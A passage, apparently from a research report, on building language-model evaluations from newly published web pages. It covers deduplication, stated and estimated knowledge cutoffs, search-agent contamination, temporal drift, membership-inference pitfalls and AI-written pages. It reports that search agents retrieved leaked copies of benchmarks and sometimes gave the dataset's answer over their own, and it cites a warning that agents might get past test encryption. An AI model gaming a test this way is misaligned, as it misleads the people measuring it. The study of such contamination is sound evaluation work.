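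Strict rules also change what kind of page remains. Suppose each 100 words of a page have a 5% chance of containing a string that matches older text, and one match is enough to drop the page. Then 86% of 300-word pages remain, but only 21% of 3,000-word pages do. The rule removes long articles, along with legal commentary, book reviews and other pages that quote a lot. The remaining pages are unusually original, so they will probably be harder for models to predict than a typical new page.

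Some of the text that remains after copied text is removed may also be junk. This happened in the 2013 snapshot that Penedo and colleagues deduplicated, where the copied text was better than what remained. *FineWeb2* uses the number of copies to decide which texts to repeat in training, and this helped in languages where removing duplicates had made little difference. A rule against copied text removes a lot of good writing from both test sets and training sets, though the two have different needs.

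Light filtering keeps new pages much as readers see them, including boilerplate such as cookie notices and standard terms. Every model predicts boilerplate easily, so it rarely changes a ranking, but it makes the differences between models' scores smaller. If two models score 0.640 and 0.620 on ordinary text and both score 0.050 on boilerplate, they score 0.463 and 0.449 on a set that is 30% boilerplate, and the difference falls from 0.020 to 0.014.

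Boilerplate also causes false matches in the search for copies. When Metales and colleagues deleted every line that occurred in at least 20 articles, the share of linked pairs that were real copies rose from 82% to 97%, while the share of articles with a copy stayed at 18.9%. This step takes little effort, and most testers should probably include it.

A good compromise for prediction tests is to keep the page but leave copied passages out of the score. The model still reads them as context, and the tester averages the loss over the remaining text. Only matches of at least a few hundred characters should count as copied, because shorter ones include common phrases, and skipping those would make the test artificially hard. In question-answering tests, the tester has to drop any question whose answer lies in a copied passage.

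Whether to remove copied passages depends on the purpose of the test. Long ones need to be removed when comparing how well two similar models predict new text, because even 1% of the text can reverse their order. If the goal is to estimate how well a model predicts the web as people read it, removing quotations and notices would bias the result. The model assigns a probability to every token, so a single run per model is enough to compute scores with and without the copied passages and see whether the filter changes the ranking.

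## Whether the model has really not seen the page

A page is no use as a test if the model trained on it, even if all its text is new. Testers usually guard against this by comparing the page's date with the model's stated cutoff. The comparison works only if none of the training data is newer than the cutoff, and developers don't always use "cutoff" to mean that.

### What a stated cutoff covers

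A model can have several cutoffs because developers collect data for each training stage at a different time. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* (2026), the information page for an open-weight model, lists a cutoff of September 2025 for the pretraining data and May 2026 for the data in the later stages, which turn the base model into an assistant. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B* (2026), the page for a smaller model, lists June 2025 and February 2026. A web page from January 2026 is therefore newer than Ultra's pretraining data, but the finished assistant may have trained on it. Assistant training uses much less text than pretraining, so it is less likely to include any one page, although developers can base exercises on recent pages.

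Anthropic's *Models overview* separates a model's training data cutoff from its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive. The training data cutoff is January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and July 2025 for the older Sonnet 4.5, while their reliable knowledge cutoffs are August 2025 and January 2025. The gap makes sense because people keep writing about an event for months, so a collection that closes in July has much more text about events in January than about events in June.

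Most users want the earlier date, the reliable knowledge cutoff, but a tester who used it for Sonnet 4.6 would accept up to five months of pages that the model may have trained on. The two dates are easy to confuse because Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* mixes them. It states that Sonnet 4.6 "was trained on data up until August 2025", which is the reliable knowledge cutoff, but for Haiku 4.5 it gives July 2025, which is the training data cutoff.

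Other developers are less clear about their cutoffs. In the comparison by Pęzik and colleagues, 12 of 35 models had no stated cutoff, including every model from DeepSeek, Mistral and Amazon. They also found two dates from AI21 for its Jamba Large 1.7, one in March 2024 and the other in August.

Trade secrecy explains some of this silence, but a single date may also be hard to give when the data come from many sources. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) reports, for example, that the model OLMo was trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 and on web crawls that ran until June.

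### Estimating the cutoff from versions of a text

Cheng and colleagues wanted to estimate cutoffs without access to the training data. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model fits best. Their main test set is 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, each saved once a month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% for each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. Every month has the same articles, so a change of topic cannot explain the low point.

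The method worked well for Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were all trained on the Pile, a public dataset. Their perplexity was lowest on versions of Wikipedia pages from March 2020, the same month as the dataset's copy of Wikipedia. The RedPajama models were trained on a copy from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

To explain the mismatch, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for versions of the same articles. They found two causes:

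- New Common Crawl snapshots contain a lot of old text. A snapshot from 2023 includes copies of Wikipedia articles that date back as far as 2016, and over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.
- Duplicate removal had missed many copies, including some that differed only in spacing or in the numbers of their citations, so the old versions counted many times over.

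Copies can put a page's text in the training data even when the original site is excluded. Falcon-RW's developers excluded wikipedia.org, but the model's perplexity still had a clear low point around January 2020 because other sites had republished Wikipedia's articles.

These results matter to someone who relies on a model for current tax rules, but a tester can't use the effective cutoff to decide which pages a model hasn't seen. The effective cutoff shows which versions dominate the training data, but the data may also include newer ones. If a tester took 2019 as RedPajama's cutoff and tested a model trained on it with Wikipedia text from 2022, most of that text would already be in the 2023 copy of Wikipedia in the training data.

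The estimates also get worse for newer models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to five models with a cutoff of December 2023, and the estimates ranged from September 2018 to November 2020. Across 13 base models, including eight that Cheng and colleagues had tested, the average error was 2.71 years.

Their own method estimates the cutoff from verb tense. They give a base model the words "In 2021 there", repeat this with other years, and check whether a past verb such as "was" is more likely to come next than a present or future one such as "is" or "will". The estimate is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely. Its average error was 0.85 years, which is much better but still too large for a tester to determine whether a page from a particular month is safe to use.

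The experiment also supports the idea that one model can have several cutoffs within pretraining. OLMo 2 trained first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, curated one. The implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-parameter version, and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion one, from the first stage to the second.

### Estimating the cutoff from events

For hosted models that don't provide token probabilities, testers can ask about events instead. LLMLagBench, a test by Pęzik and colleagues, has 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably in advance, such as the date of an actor's death. Another language model marks each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then looks for one or more dates at which the average mark drops abruptly.

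Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, the second close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had one drop, in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff of July 2024.

Pęzik and colleagues also publish each model's average mark for every month on a live leaderboard. The leaderboard's last column gives the model's mark for events in the first month after its stated cutoff, which should be close to zero.

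| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected drops | Mark for the next month (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022, January 2025 | 0.07 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 | 0.00 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | December 2024 | 1.03 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.00 |
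| GPT-5 | 30 September 2024 | June 2024, October 2024 | 0.36 |

The two Grok models stand out because both answered roughly half of the questions about December 2024 correctly, and Grok 3's scores stayed high until the middle of that month. Guessing can't explain this, because both models' scores fell to 0.23 or less in January. Some of their training data must be newer than November. GPT-5's score of 0.36 for October 2024 is weaker evidence, since there are only about 30 questions a month and some have just two plausible answers.

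If a model knows about an event after its stated cutoff, that date is wrong. But a model that knows nothing about an event may still have trained on pages from that month, so event questions can't establish that a threshold is safe. Opus 4.5 has a detected drop in January 2025, but it scored 0.46 for April and its stated cutoff is August. A tester who treated January as the end of its training data would accept several months of pages that the model may well have seen.

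The estimates also depend on what the questions are about. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, while its performance on news questions dropped in February and September 2023. For GPT-5, the financial facts gave an estimated cutoff in the third quarter of 2024, in line with the stated date. *HindsightBench* (2026) tested 15 models from seven developers on economic decisions and measured cutoffs up to eight months earlier than the stated ones.

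For more recent models, the evidence is thin. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a blog post that collects developers' statements, gives GPT-5.5 a cutoff of 1 December 2025, while the website *AI Model Knowledge Comparison* estimates from its own test that the model's knowledge ends in June or July 2025. The website's estimates may be too early. It puts the end of Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge between May and July 2024, but that model scores 1.57 out of 2 on the LLMLagBench leaderboard for events in November 2024.

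Asking a model for its cutoff is no substitute for these checks. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, almost three years before its published cutoff. Qian and colleagues also asked GPT-5 whether it knew individual facts. It denied knowing 46% of the facts from the period it demonstrably knew about, yet it picked the right value for 75% of those it denied knowing, compared with about 27% expected by chance. When they told it to answer as if on a past date, it claimed prior knowledge of 1% of the facts instead of 39%, but its accuracy hardly changed (75% instead of 76%).

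### The release date of downloadable weights

For models whose weights anyone can download, the release date remains the firmest limit, because a saved copy of the weights doesn't change.

Suppose a developer states a cutoff of January and releases the weights on 1 July. The model may have trained on any page from January or earlier. Pages from February to June are uncertain, because the tester has only the developer's word that no stage of training used them. Pages created after the release are safe to test on, because the model cannot have trained on them.

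A tester who wants a guarantee that the model has not seen a page has to use pages created after the model's release. Although training takes months, some training data can date from shortly before release. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June 2026 with assistant training data that ran into May, a gap of five weeks at most.

The release date has to be that of the exact file under test. DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and a revised version, R1-0528, in late May, but the table by Pęzik and colleagues lists the revised version with the January date. Anyone who relied on that date would treat as unseen four months of pages that the revision could have trained on. It helps to record a hash of the weights and the date they became available, so that others can check that they have the same version.

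The tester also needs proof that the page is newer than the release. The page's domain being first registered in July proves this, but the page's first capture by an archive does not.

### Hosted models that change

The release date is a much weaker guarantee for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can replace the model and keep the name. Suppose a tester scores a hosted model in August on pages from July, and the developer switches to a newer version in October. If another researcher repeats the test under the same name in November, the new version may have trained on the July pages. Its score would then improve, and outsiders couldn't tell why.

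Some developers offer fixed versions to avoid this kind of confusion. Anthropic has snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model, and aliases, which are names that can point to different snapshots over time. A tester should use a snapshot and record its full name. Outsiders still can't inspect the weights behind that name, so the tester has to trust the developer not to change them. The developer has a reason not to, because a silent change would cause trouble for its own customers.

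Testing a model through an intermediary adds another uncertainty. Qian and colleagues accessed their largest models through a service that forwards requests to various providers, and they dropped one model because they could not verify which version they were testing. *HindsightBench* found that its main result changed when a provider served the same model at a different numerical precision. A tester could easily mistake such a change for an effect of training data.

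### Models that can search the web

A model with web search can look up a page that appeared after its training. Keeping the page out of the training data therefore doesn't ensure that the model has not seen it, because the model may find the answer during the test.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often search agents found copies of the test they were taking. They ran three agents from the company Perplexity on three established tests, Humanity's Last Exam, the science test GPQA and the fact-recall test SimpleQA, and recorded every source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent had found a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models.

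| Test | Share of questions contaminated, across the three agents |
| --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% to 3.44% |
| GPQA | 1.90% to 4.15% |
| SimpleQA | 0.99% to 1.20% |

Sometimes an agent worked out its own answer, noticed that the dataset had a different one, and gave the dataset's instead. To check that the contaminated questions weren't simply easier, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the overall Humanity's Last Exam score is only about half a point, which would matter mainly in a close ranking.

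The true rate is probably higher. The check counted only pages on one site with the test's name in their address, so it missed blogs, papers and copies under other names. The rates may not apply to agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

To keep out leaked answers, Han and colleagues limited the agents' searches to pages from before each test's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, most clearly for the Deep Research agent on Humanity's Last Exam. But the filter may have removed useful sources along with leaked answers. It also relies on the dates in Perplexity's index and can let through pages without a machine-readable date, and most pages have none.

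Models that can search the web are especially likely to find the answers to tests built from new pages, because the source of every question is online. To test the model itself, the tester has to switch search off. This is simple with downloaded weights, which the tester can run on a computer without an internet connection, but with a hosted model the tester has to trust that the setting works. Log loss tests mostly avoid the problem, because a base model that only assigns probabilities to a given text can't search.

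### Why a test set expires

Pages from July 2026 can be safe for testing every model released before July, but developers may train later models on them. *AI Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a list regularly updated by the company Temso, gave June as the latest stated cutoff in November 2026, for GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's current models. If the stated dates are right, pages from July are still post-cutoff for these models, but they probably won't be for models a generation or two later.

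Scores that testers have already measured remain valid after the pages become training data for newer models, because the older models' weights don't change. But if testers add a newer model to the same table, it may have seen pages that the older models have not, which can make progress look faster than it was. Testers can no longer be sure whether the new model saw a given page, since a crawler may have missed it or a filter may have removed it.

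### Ways to delay or avoid expiry

Testers can hide their questions about new pages by keeping them private until the scoring is over or by publishing them only in an encrypted file. Keeping them private until then protects the questions for the first round, provided that nobody leaks them and that the developers of hosted models don't keep the questions they receive. Encryption keeps crawlers from reading the questions, but only until someone posts a decrypted copy. Han and colleagues also warn that more capable agents may learn to get past simple encryption.

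Restricting access has a similar weakness. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both require users to request access on Hugging Face, but the copies the search agents found were ones other people had re-uploaded without that restriction.

Test makers also put canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters, into their files so that developers can find and remove the files before training. This depends on developers looking for the string and on everyone who shares the test leaving it in. Han and colleagues found that some people had cut the strings out of their copies of both tests.

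None of these methods helps much with a test that uses the web pages themselves, because a tester can't encrypt someone else's website or put a marker in it.

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) shows why choosing test pages only from sites that block AI crawlers gives limited assurance that a model hasn't seen them. Common Crawl follows the file's instructions only when it crawls, so pages it saved before a site opted out stay in its collection. When Fan and colleagues removed every site whose robots.txt blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a training set drawn from Common Crawl, the number of tokens fell by 8%.

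Much of the blocked text remained in copies on other sites. Removing the blocked sites reduced the share of documents that had a long passage in common with a New York Times page from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles. A new page on a blocked site is safer than an old one, because no crawler could have saved it before the block. But this protection only works if every developer's crawler obeys robots.txt and nobody copies the page. Drawing test pages from blocked sites would also skew the sample towards news, science and medicine, which dominate the list of sites that Fan and colleagues removed most often.

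The remaining option is to replace the test set regularly. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models use evidence that conflicts with what they learned, does this in dated batches. It has 900 questions about events from November 2024 to November 2025 and 902 about events from December 2025 to April 2026. It also asks each question without the accompanying passage, which can catch questions the model can already answer despite their dates. Log loss tests have no equally direct check, because a low loss may mean either that the model has seen the page or that the page is easy to predict.

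Replacing the test pages regularly takes continuing work, but it doesn't require developers to filter their data or other people to keep the test secret. For hosted models, it offers good protection only if the tester scores a fixed version of the model soon after collecting the pages.

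## Whether scores can be compared across models and months

When a tester replaces the pages every month, scores from different months can't be compared directly, even though no tested model has seen any of the pages. A model with a lower loss in October is not necessarily better than a model with a higher loss in June, because October's pages may be easier. Even on the same pages, a model with a later cutoff has an advantage, because it knows more about the period the pages come from.

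Drift is change over time in what the web contains and how it is written. New events bring new names and facts, and topics and phrases go in and out of fashion. The mix of sites in an archive changes too. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) found in *TiC-LM* that the share of Wikipedia and news pages in Common Crawl fell sharply in 2017. A test set of new domains also depends on who registers domains that month. Since late 2022, AI has written a growing share of new pages.

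### What older training data costs

To measure the effect of dates alone, one can train two models that differ only in the period of their training data. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) did this in *Mind the Gap* with two collections of news articles and one of arXiv abstracts. One model in each pair trained on documents up to September 2017. The other trained on the same amount of text, but its data extended through 2018 and 2019. Both predicted the same 24,000 documents from those two years, which neither had trained on.

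| Collection | Perplexity with data through 2019 | Perplexity with data to September 2017 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMT news | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| arXiv abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

Lazaridou and colleagues compared an older and a newer model month by month, because a single model's perplexity also depends on things such as the length of that month's documents. The older model did worse the longer after its training period a document was written.

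They attribute the larger increases for CustomNews and arXiv to the rapid growth of those collections. For CustomNews, 34.8% of the newer model's training data came from the test period, compared with 6.3% for WMT. The advantage of a later cutoff therefore depends on both the date and how much recent text the developer used.

Performance fell most on names and numbers, but common nouns contributed most to the overall trend because they are so frequent. Removing recent names from the test pages would therefore solve only part of the problem. The older model also fell behind faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics.

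The experimenters also picked out 287 words that were common in the test period but rare or absent before it, such as "Novichok". The older model's perplexity on these words in the WMT test was 110 overall, but it was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document and 76 the second time if the first mention was still within the model's context. The model can copy a new name once it has appeared on the page. Short excerpts will therefore probably exaggerate an older model's disadvantage, because a larger share of the new words in them are first mentions.

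These models had only 287 million parameters. Larger models in the same study got worse in the same way, and a smaller model with recent data could beat a 60% larger one with older data. A tester could misread that ranking as a difference in skill.

### Eleven years of web crawls

Li, Armandpour and colleagues measured the effect on general web text with larger models. They used 114 monthly Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024 and held out some pages from each for testing. In one series of runs, they trained seven 3-billion-parameter models from scratch, with cutoffs about two years apart.

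Some months are harder than others, so the July 2024 model's loss on the same month's pages was subtracted from every score. The difference shows how much worse a model did than one trained on data from the whole period. The table gives the average difference for months after each model's cutoff, which can be up to eleven years later.

| Test text | Added log loss on later months |
| --- | --- |
| Documentation of PyTorch (a programming library released in 2016) | 0.196 |
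| General web pages | 0.163 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.146 |
| News pages | 0.107 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.066 |
| Documentation of NumPy (an older programming library) | 0.015 |
| Answers on a mathematics forum | −0.022 |

The rows do not all use the same formula for perplexity, so only large differences between them are meaningful. A later cutoff is not always an advantage. On the mathematics answers, models with earlier cutoffs did slightly better than the newest one. Crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful training data for that source, and they made up a smaller share of the newest model's data.

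General web pages changed faster than news, which would be surprising if drift came mainly from new events. A changing mix of sites and page formats could explain it.

The earlier models in the series had also trained on fewer tokens, but their earlier cutoff dates are the more likely cause of their higher loss. On months before their own cutoffs, their average difference from the newest model was only −0.003.

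These figures give a rough yearly rate. If all pairs of cutoffs and later months count equally, the average distance between them is about a third of the eleven years, or 3.7 years. If the penalty of 0.163 grew steadily, it would increase by about 0.04 nats per token each year, or 0.013 bits per byte at 4.5 bytes per token. The four large open models that Magic scored on research papers were only 0.017 bits per byte apart.

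The true rate for newly created pages could be higher or lower. A crawl snapshot contains many old pages that are still online, so the web seems to change more slowly than new pages do. But the experimenters removed duplicates only within each month, so the July 2024 model may have trained on another month's copy of a test page. That would make the older models look worse by comparison.

A later cutoff can also keep helping after the training data include the month being tested. On complete copies of Wikipedia, a model's performance on a given month's text could peak when its training data extended years beyond that month. Two models with cutoffs after an event can still differ in how much text about it they were trained on.

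### Three sources, three trends

In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used existing open models instead of training new ones, and scored them on dated text from several sources. They measured bits per character, which serves the same purpose as bits per byte.

Loss rose over time on BBC news but stayed flat on Wikipedia, because most of the new Wikipedia text was about old subjects. GPT-4o classified about 500 samples from the two sources, labelling 97.8% of the Wikipedia text as historical and 91.9% of the BBC text as recent.

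Loss on arXiv papers fell sharply around March 2024, when ChatGPT had more than 1.8 billion monthly visits. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scientists had begun to write more like language models, which made their papers easier to predict. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating LLMs at Evaluating Temporal Generalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found a slight downward trend in papers from September 2015 to January 2024, a period mostly before ChatGPT existed. That study had too few papers for stable monthly averages and smoothed the curve. The sudden fall could also come from a change in the mix of fields sampled.

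A tester who used only one of these sources would conclude that models get worse quickly after release, hardly get worse, or get better, depending on the source. The models' weights did not change, so the trends must come from the texts and how well they match what the models learned.

Tests with questions have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues also asked models forecasting questions from a prediction site. A fixed version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 got 29%, 37%, 45%, 44%, 37%, 29%, 28% and 26% right in successive two-month periods. The model didn't change, so the rise and fall must come from the questions or from chance.

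### Why more months do not settle the matter

A simple formula shows which of these effects a tester can remove. Suppose that a model's loss on pages from month *t* is

loss = *a* + *d*(*t*) + *g*(*t* − *c*)

Here *a* is the model's underlying loss (lower for a more skilful model), *d*(*t*) is the difficulty of the month's pages, *c* is the model's cutoff, and *g* is the penalty for the time between the cutoff and the pages' creation.

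If two models A and B predict the same pages, *d*(*t*) is the same for both and disappears when the tester subtracts one loss from the other. The penalties don't disappear unless the cutoffs are equal. If *g* grows by a constant amount γ each month, the difference is

loss of A − loss of B = (*a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub>) + γ(*c*<sub>B</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>)

The month *t* no longer appears, so the model with the later cutoff has the same advantage every month, which looks just like a difference in skill.

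In a made-up example, model A is better than model B, with an underlying loss of 0.630 bits per byte against 0.636. A's cutoff is January 2025 and B's is January 2026. The penalty is 0.001 a month, close to the rate estimated above.

| Month of the pages | Difficulty | Loss of A | Loss of B | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.642 | 0.006 |
| August 2026 | +0.020 | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.006 |
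| September 2026 | −0.010 | 0.640 | 0.634 | 0.006 |

B's loss is 0.006 lower than A's every month, although A is the better model by the same amount. The tester sees only the two loss columns, and another explanation fits them perfectly, with no penalty for age, underlying losses of 0.648 for A and 0.642 for B, and monthly difficulties of 0, +0.021 and −0.008. Both explanations would fit another hundred months of pages equally well.

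The gap between a model's training cutoff and a page's creation is the page's month minus the cutoff month, so any two of these determine the third. Demographers have the same difficulty with age, calendar year and year of birth.

Data from more months can show whether the penalty is linear. If it rose quickly at first and then levelled off, A's disadvantage would shrink as the pages got newer. But a constant difference between the models' scores is compatible with a linear penalty of any slope, including zero.

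The tester could instead score each model on pages from six months after its own cutoff. The gap is then equal for all models, so *g* cancels. But the pages now come from different months, so differences in their difficulty no longer cancel.

This could decide a ranking on Uncheatable Eval's leaderboard, where Ministral-3-3B leads Llama-2-13B by only about 0.005 bits per byte. Llama 2's pretraining data ended in September 2022. Ministral has no stated cutoff but came out in December 2025, so its data are probably at least two years newer. At 0.013 bits per byte a year, two years would account for a difference of about 0.026, five times Ministral's lead. Newer data could therefore explain the entire lead, though the rate may well be lower for some of the leaderboard's sources, such as scientific papers.

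### What would separate skill from dates

The simplest solution is to compare models with equal cutoffs, because the penalty is the same for both. This works only if the developers define the cutoff date the same way. Even then, one developer may have used much more text than the other from the year before the cutoff, and the CustomNews result suggests this matters.

A developer could also measure the penalty directly by training the same model twice, with data ending at different dates. The two controlled experiments above did this, but with small models. Doing it with a large model would be expensive, and an outsider can't do it. Using the penalty measured on small models is better than assuming zero, but the tester should try several values and check whether the ranking changes.

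An easier check is to compare the models on pages from before both cutoffs. The penalty should be small on those pages, so a difference in loss is closer to a difference in skill. Li, Guo and colleagues compared LLaMA with Llama 2 this way. The two models did about equally well on text from years that both had covered, and LLaMA fell behind only on later text. However, both models may have trained on the old pages, and the check fails if one has memorised more of them than the other.

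Slowly changing subjects, such as mathematics, can help show whether a newer model leads because of its later cutoff. The cutoff may explain a lead on news that doesn't extend to mathematics, but it is a less likely explanation if the model leads by a similar margin on both. A model can also be better at mathematics for unrelated reasons, so the comparison needs more than one slowly changing subject.

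### A warning from attempts to detect training data

Researchers in the neighbouring field of membership inference have already mistaken the effect of dates for evidence that a model trained on a text. They try to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method is to measure the model's loss on the text and treat a low loss as a sign that the model trained on it.

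Testing such a method requires texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. Several studies used old Wikipedia pages for the first group and pages created after the cutoff for the second. The methods seemed to work well.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*. They used the Pythia models, whose public training set, the Pile, has a held-out portion from the same period. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text not used in training, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the results on Wikipedia for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

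| Method | Other texts from the same period | Other texts from August 2023 or later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss alone | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss compared with that of a second model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The training texts in both columns came from the Pile, whose copy of Wikipedia dates from before March 2020, and only the comparison texts differed. The methods did little better than guessing when the comparison texts were the same age as the training texts, but appeared to succeed when the comparison texts were more than three years newer. The first result means that training on a text had hardly lowered the model's loss on it. Duan and colleagues conclude that thresholds chosen this way are "testing for temporal shift rather than membership".

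The newer pages also repeated less of the training data, which is part of the reason newer text is harder for the model. On average, 13.9% of their seven-word sequences occurred somewhere in the Pile, compared with over 30% for the held-out pages of the same period.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) made an even more direct comparison, between held-out Wikipedia pages and pages from after 2023. The model had trained on neither group, but the methods still told them apart.

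Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that a classifier can tell older pages from newer ones even better without the language model. They trained one that looks only at which words occur in a page, and tested it on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and after 2023. When it mislabeled 5% of the newer pages as old, it correctly identified 94.7% of the older ones. The best published method that used a language model identified 43.2%. Extracting the dates mentioned in a page and checking whether any fell in 2023 or later identified 52.3%.

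They obtained similar results on eight test sets, though not all of them split the texts by date. Word use can change noticeably even within a month. Papers posted on arXiv in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command for papers submitted to a conference with a deadline that month. But one month made little difference overall. Their classifier identified 2.7% of the February papers while wrongly flagging 1% of the March ones as February papers, which isn't much better than guessing.

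*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) points out that WikiMIA-24, an updated test set, probably still has this problem, because it has a new date boundary but its pages were collected in the same way.

Differences in subject can mislead just as differences in date can. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers on detecting contamination and reports new tests. For one Pythia model, the average perplexity of arXiv text was 7.9 if the model had trained on it and 8.0 if it had not. For video subtitles, the figures were 13.2 and 12.7, so the training text was slightly harder to predict. The detection methods seemed to work when the researchers compared training texts from an easy subject with other texts from a hard one, but failed when they swapped the subjects. The methods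 did work within one subject for some data from the later training stages, which are much smaller than pretraining.

Before comparing a model's loss on old and new pages, testers can use the blind classifier of Das and colleagues to check whether a simple word count tells the two groups apart. It nearly always will if the groups are years apart, and testers then need other evidence before attributing a difference in loss to training. The comparison is much safer if the pages all come from within a month either side of a date.

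### Pages written by AI

AI-written text is a newer source of drift and affects recent pages most. Dolezal and colleagues sampled pages from the Wayback Machine for 33 months and found that about 35% of newly published English-language websites were fully or partly AI-generated by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The share was close to zero before ChatGPT.

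Pew Research Center found a similar share in a different sample. In its July 2026 snapshot, over a third of the pages published after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. The share was only 10% when older pages were included, which shows how much a test set of new pages differs from the web as a whole.

Estimates for the whole web also vary. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with Pew's 10%. They included all languages and corrected for the detectors' errors, while Pew counted English pages that one detector flagged. They also estimate that the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

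The AI-generated share of new pages may not still be rising as quickly. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by Graphite in which the AI-generated share of new English articles stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The two findings can both be right, because if AI writes a constant but large share of new pages, its share of all pages keeps growing as new pages accumulate.

### Whether AI text is easier to predict

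AI-written text probably has a lower loss than human writing. Binoculars, one of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues used, relies on a ratio of perplexities from two Falcon-7B models, which can only work if AI text is unusually predictable in some way. It also detects English text written by other companies' models, so the predictability isn't limited to one model family. The fall in loss on arXiv papers also suggests that AI text has a lower loss, though it could have other causes. Dolezal and colleagues found that new web text had a narrower range of meaning and a more positive tone than before, but they found no significant loss of stylistic diversity.

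To see how large the effect could be, suppose a model's loss is 0.650 bits per byte on human writing and 0.500 on AI text. If the AI share rises from zero to 35% over two and a half years, the average loss falls to 0.598, or by 0.021 a year. That is more than the 0.013 a year by which the loss might rise as the model gets out of date, so the measured loss would fall steadily even though the model had not changed.

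Scoring all models on the same pages removes this effect if AI text is equally easy for all of them. One reason to doubt this is that newer models have trained on more AI text. Pew found that em dashes were about twice as frequent in early 2026 as in early 2023 on pages published after ChatGPT's release, and that words such as "delve" and "testament" were more than twice as common. A model with a 2022 cutoff was trained on a web where this style was rarer. The penalty for an early cutoff may therefore be larger now than in the Common Crawl experiment, whose data ended in July 2024.

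A model may also predict text from its own family especially well. In theory it should. On text that a model P generates by sampling from its own probabilities, the average loss of another model Q is

average loss of Q = average loss of P + *D*(P, Q)

The last term measures how far Q's probabilities are from P's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models give the same probabilities. So, on average, no model can score better than P on text that P generated.

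In practice the advantage is probably smaller. People generate web text with assistants, not base models, and the training that turns a base model into an assistant changes its probabilities. People also write prompts that never appear on the page, and they edit the output. None of the web studies above measured how well models predict text from their own family. If such text made up 15% of a test set and a model's loss on it were 0.03 bits per byte lower, the model's overall score would improve by 0.0045 bits per byte, about as much as the gap between Ministral and Llama 2 above.

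Reporting the pages that a detector flags as AI-written separately seems better than dropping them, because readers can then see whether the ranking depends on them. If the tester does drop them, a detector based on perplexity will remove pages partly because they are easy to predict, which distorts the quantity the test measures. A classifier trained on labelled examples avoids some of this distortion. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, one such classifier, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged fewer human-written pages than Binoculars did on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites.

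### How defenders of the method reply

Testers can address most of the problems with comparing months by scoring every model on the same pages. Harder topics, longer documents and changes in the crawl then affect every model, though not always equally. Using the same pages doesn't resolve the objection about cutoffs.

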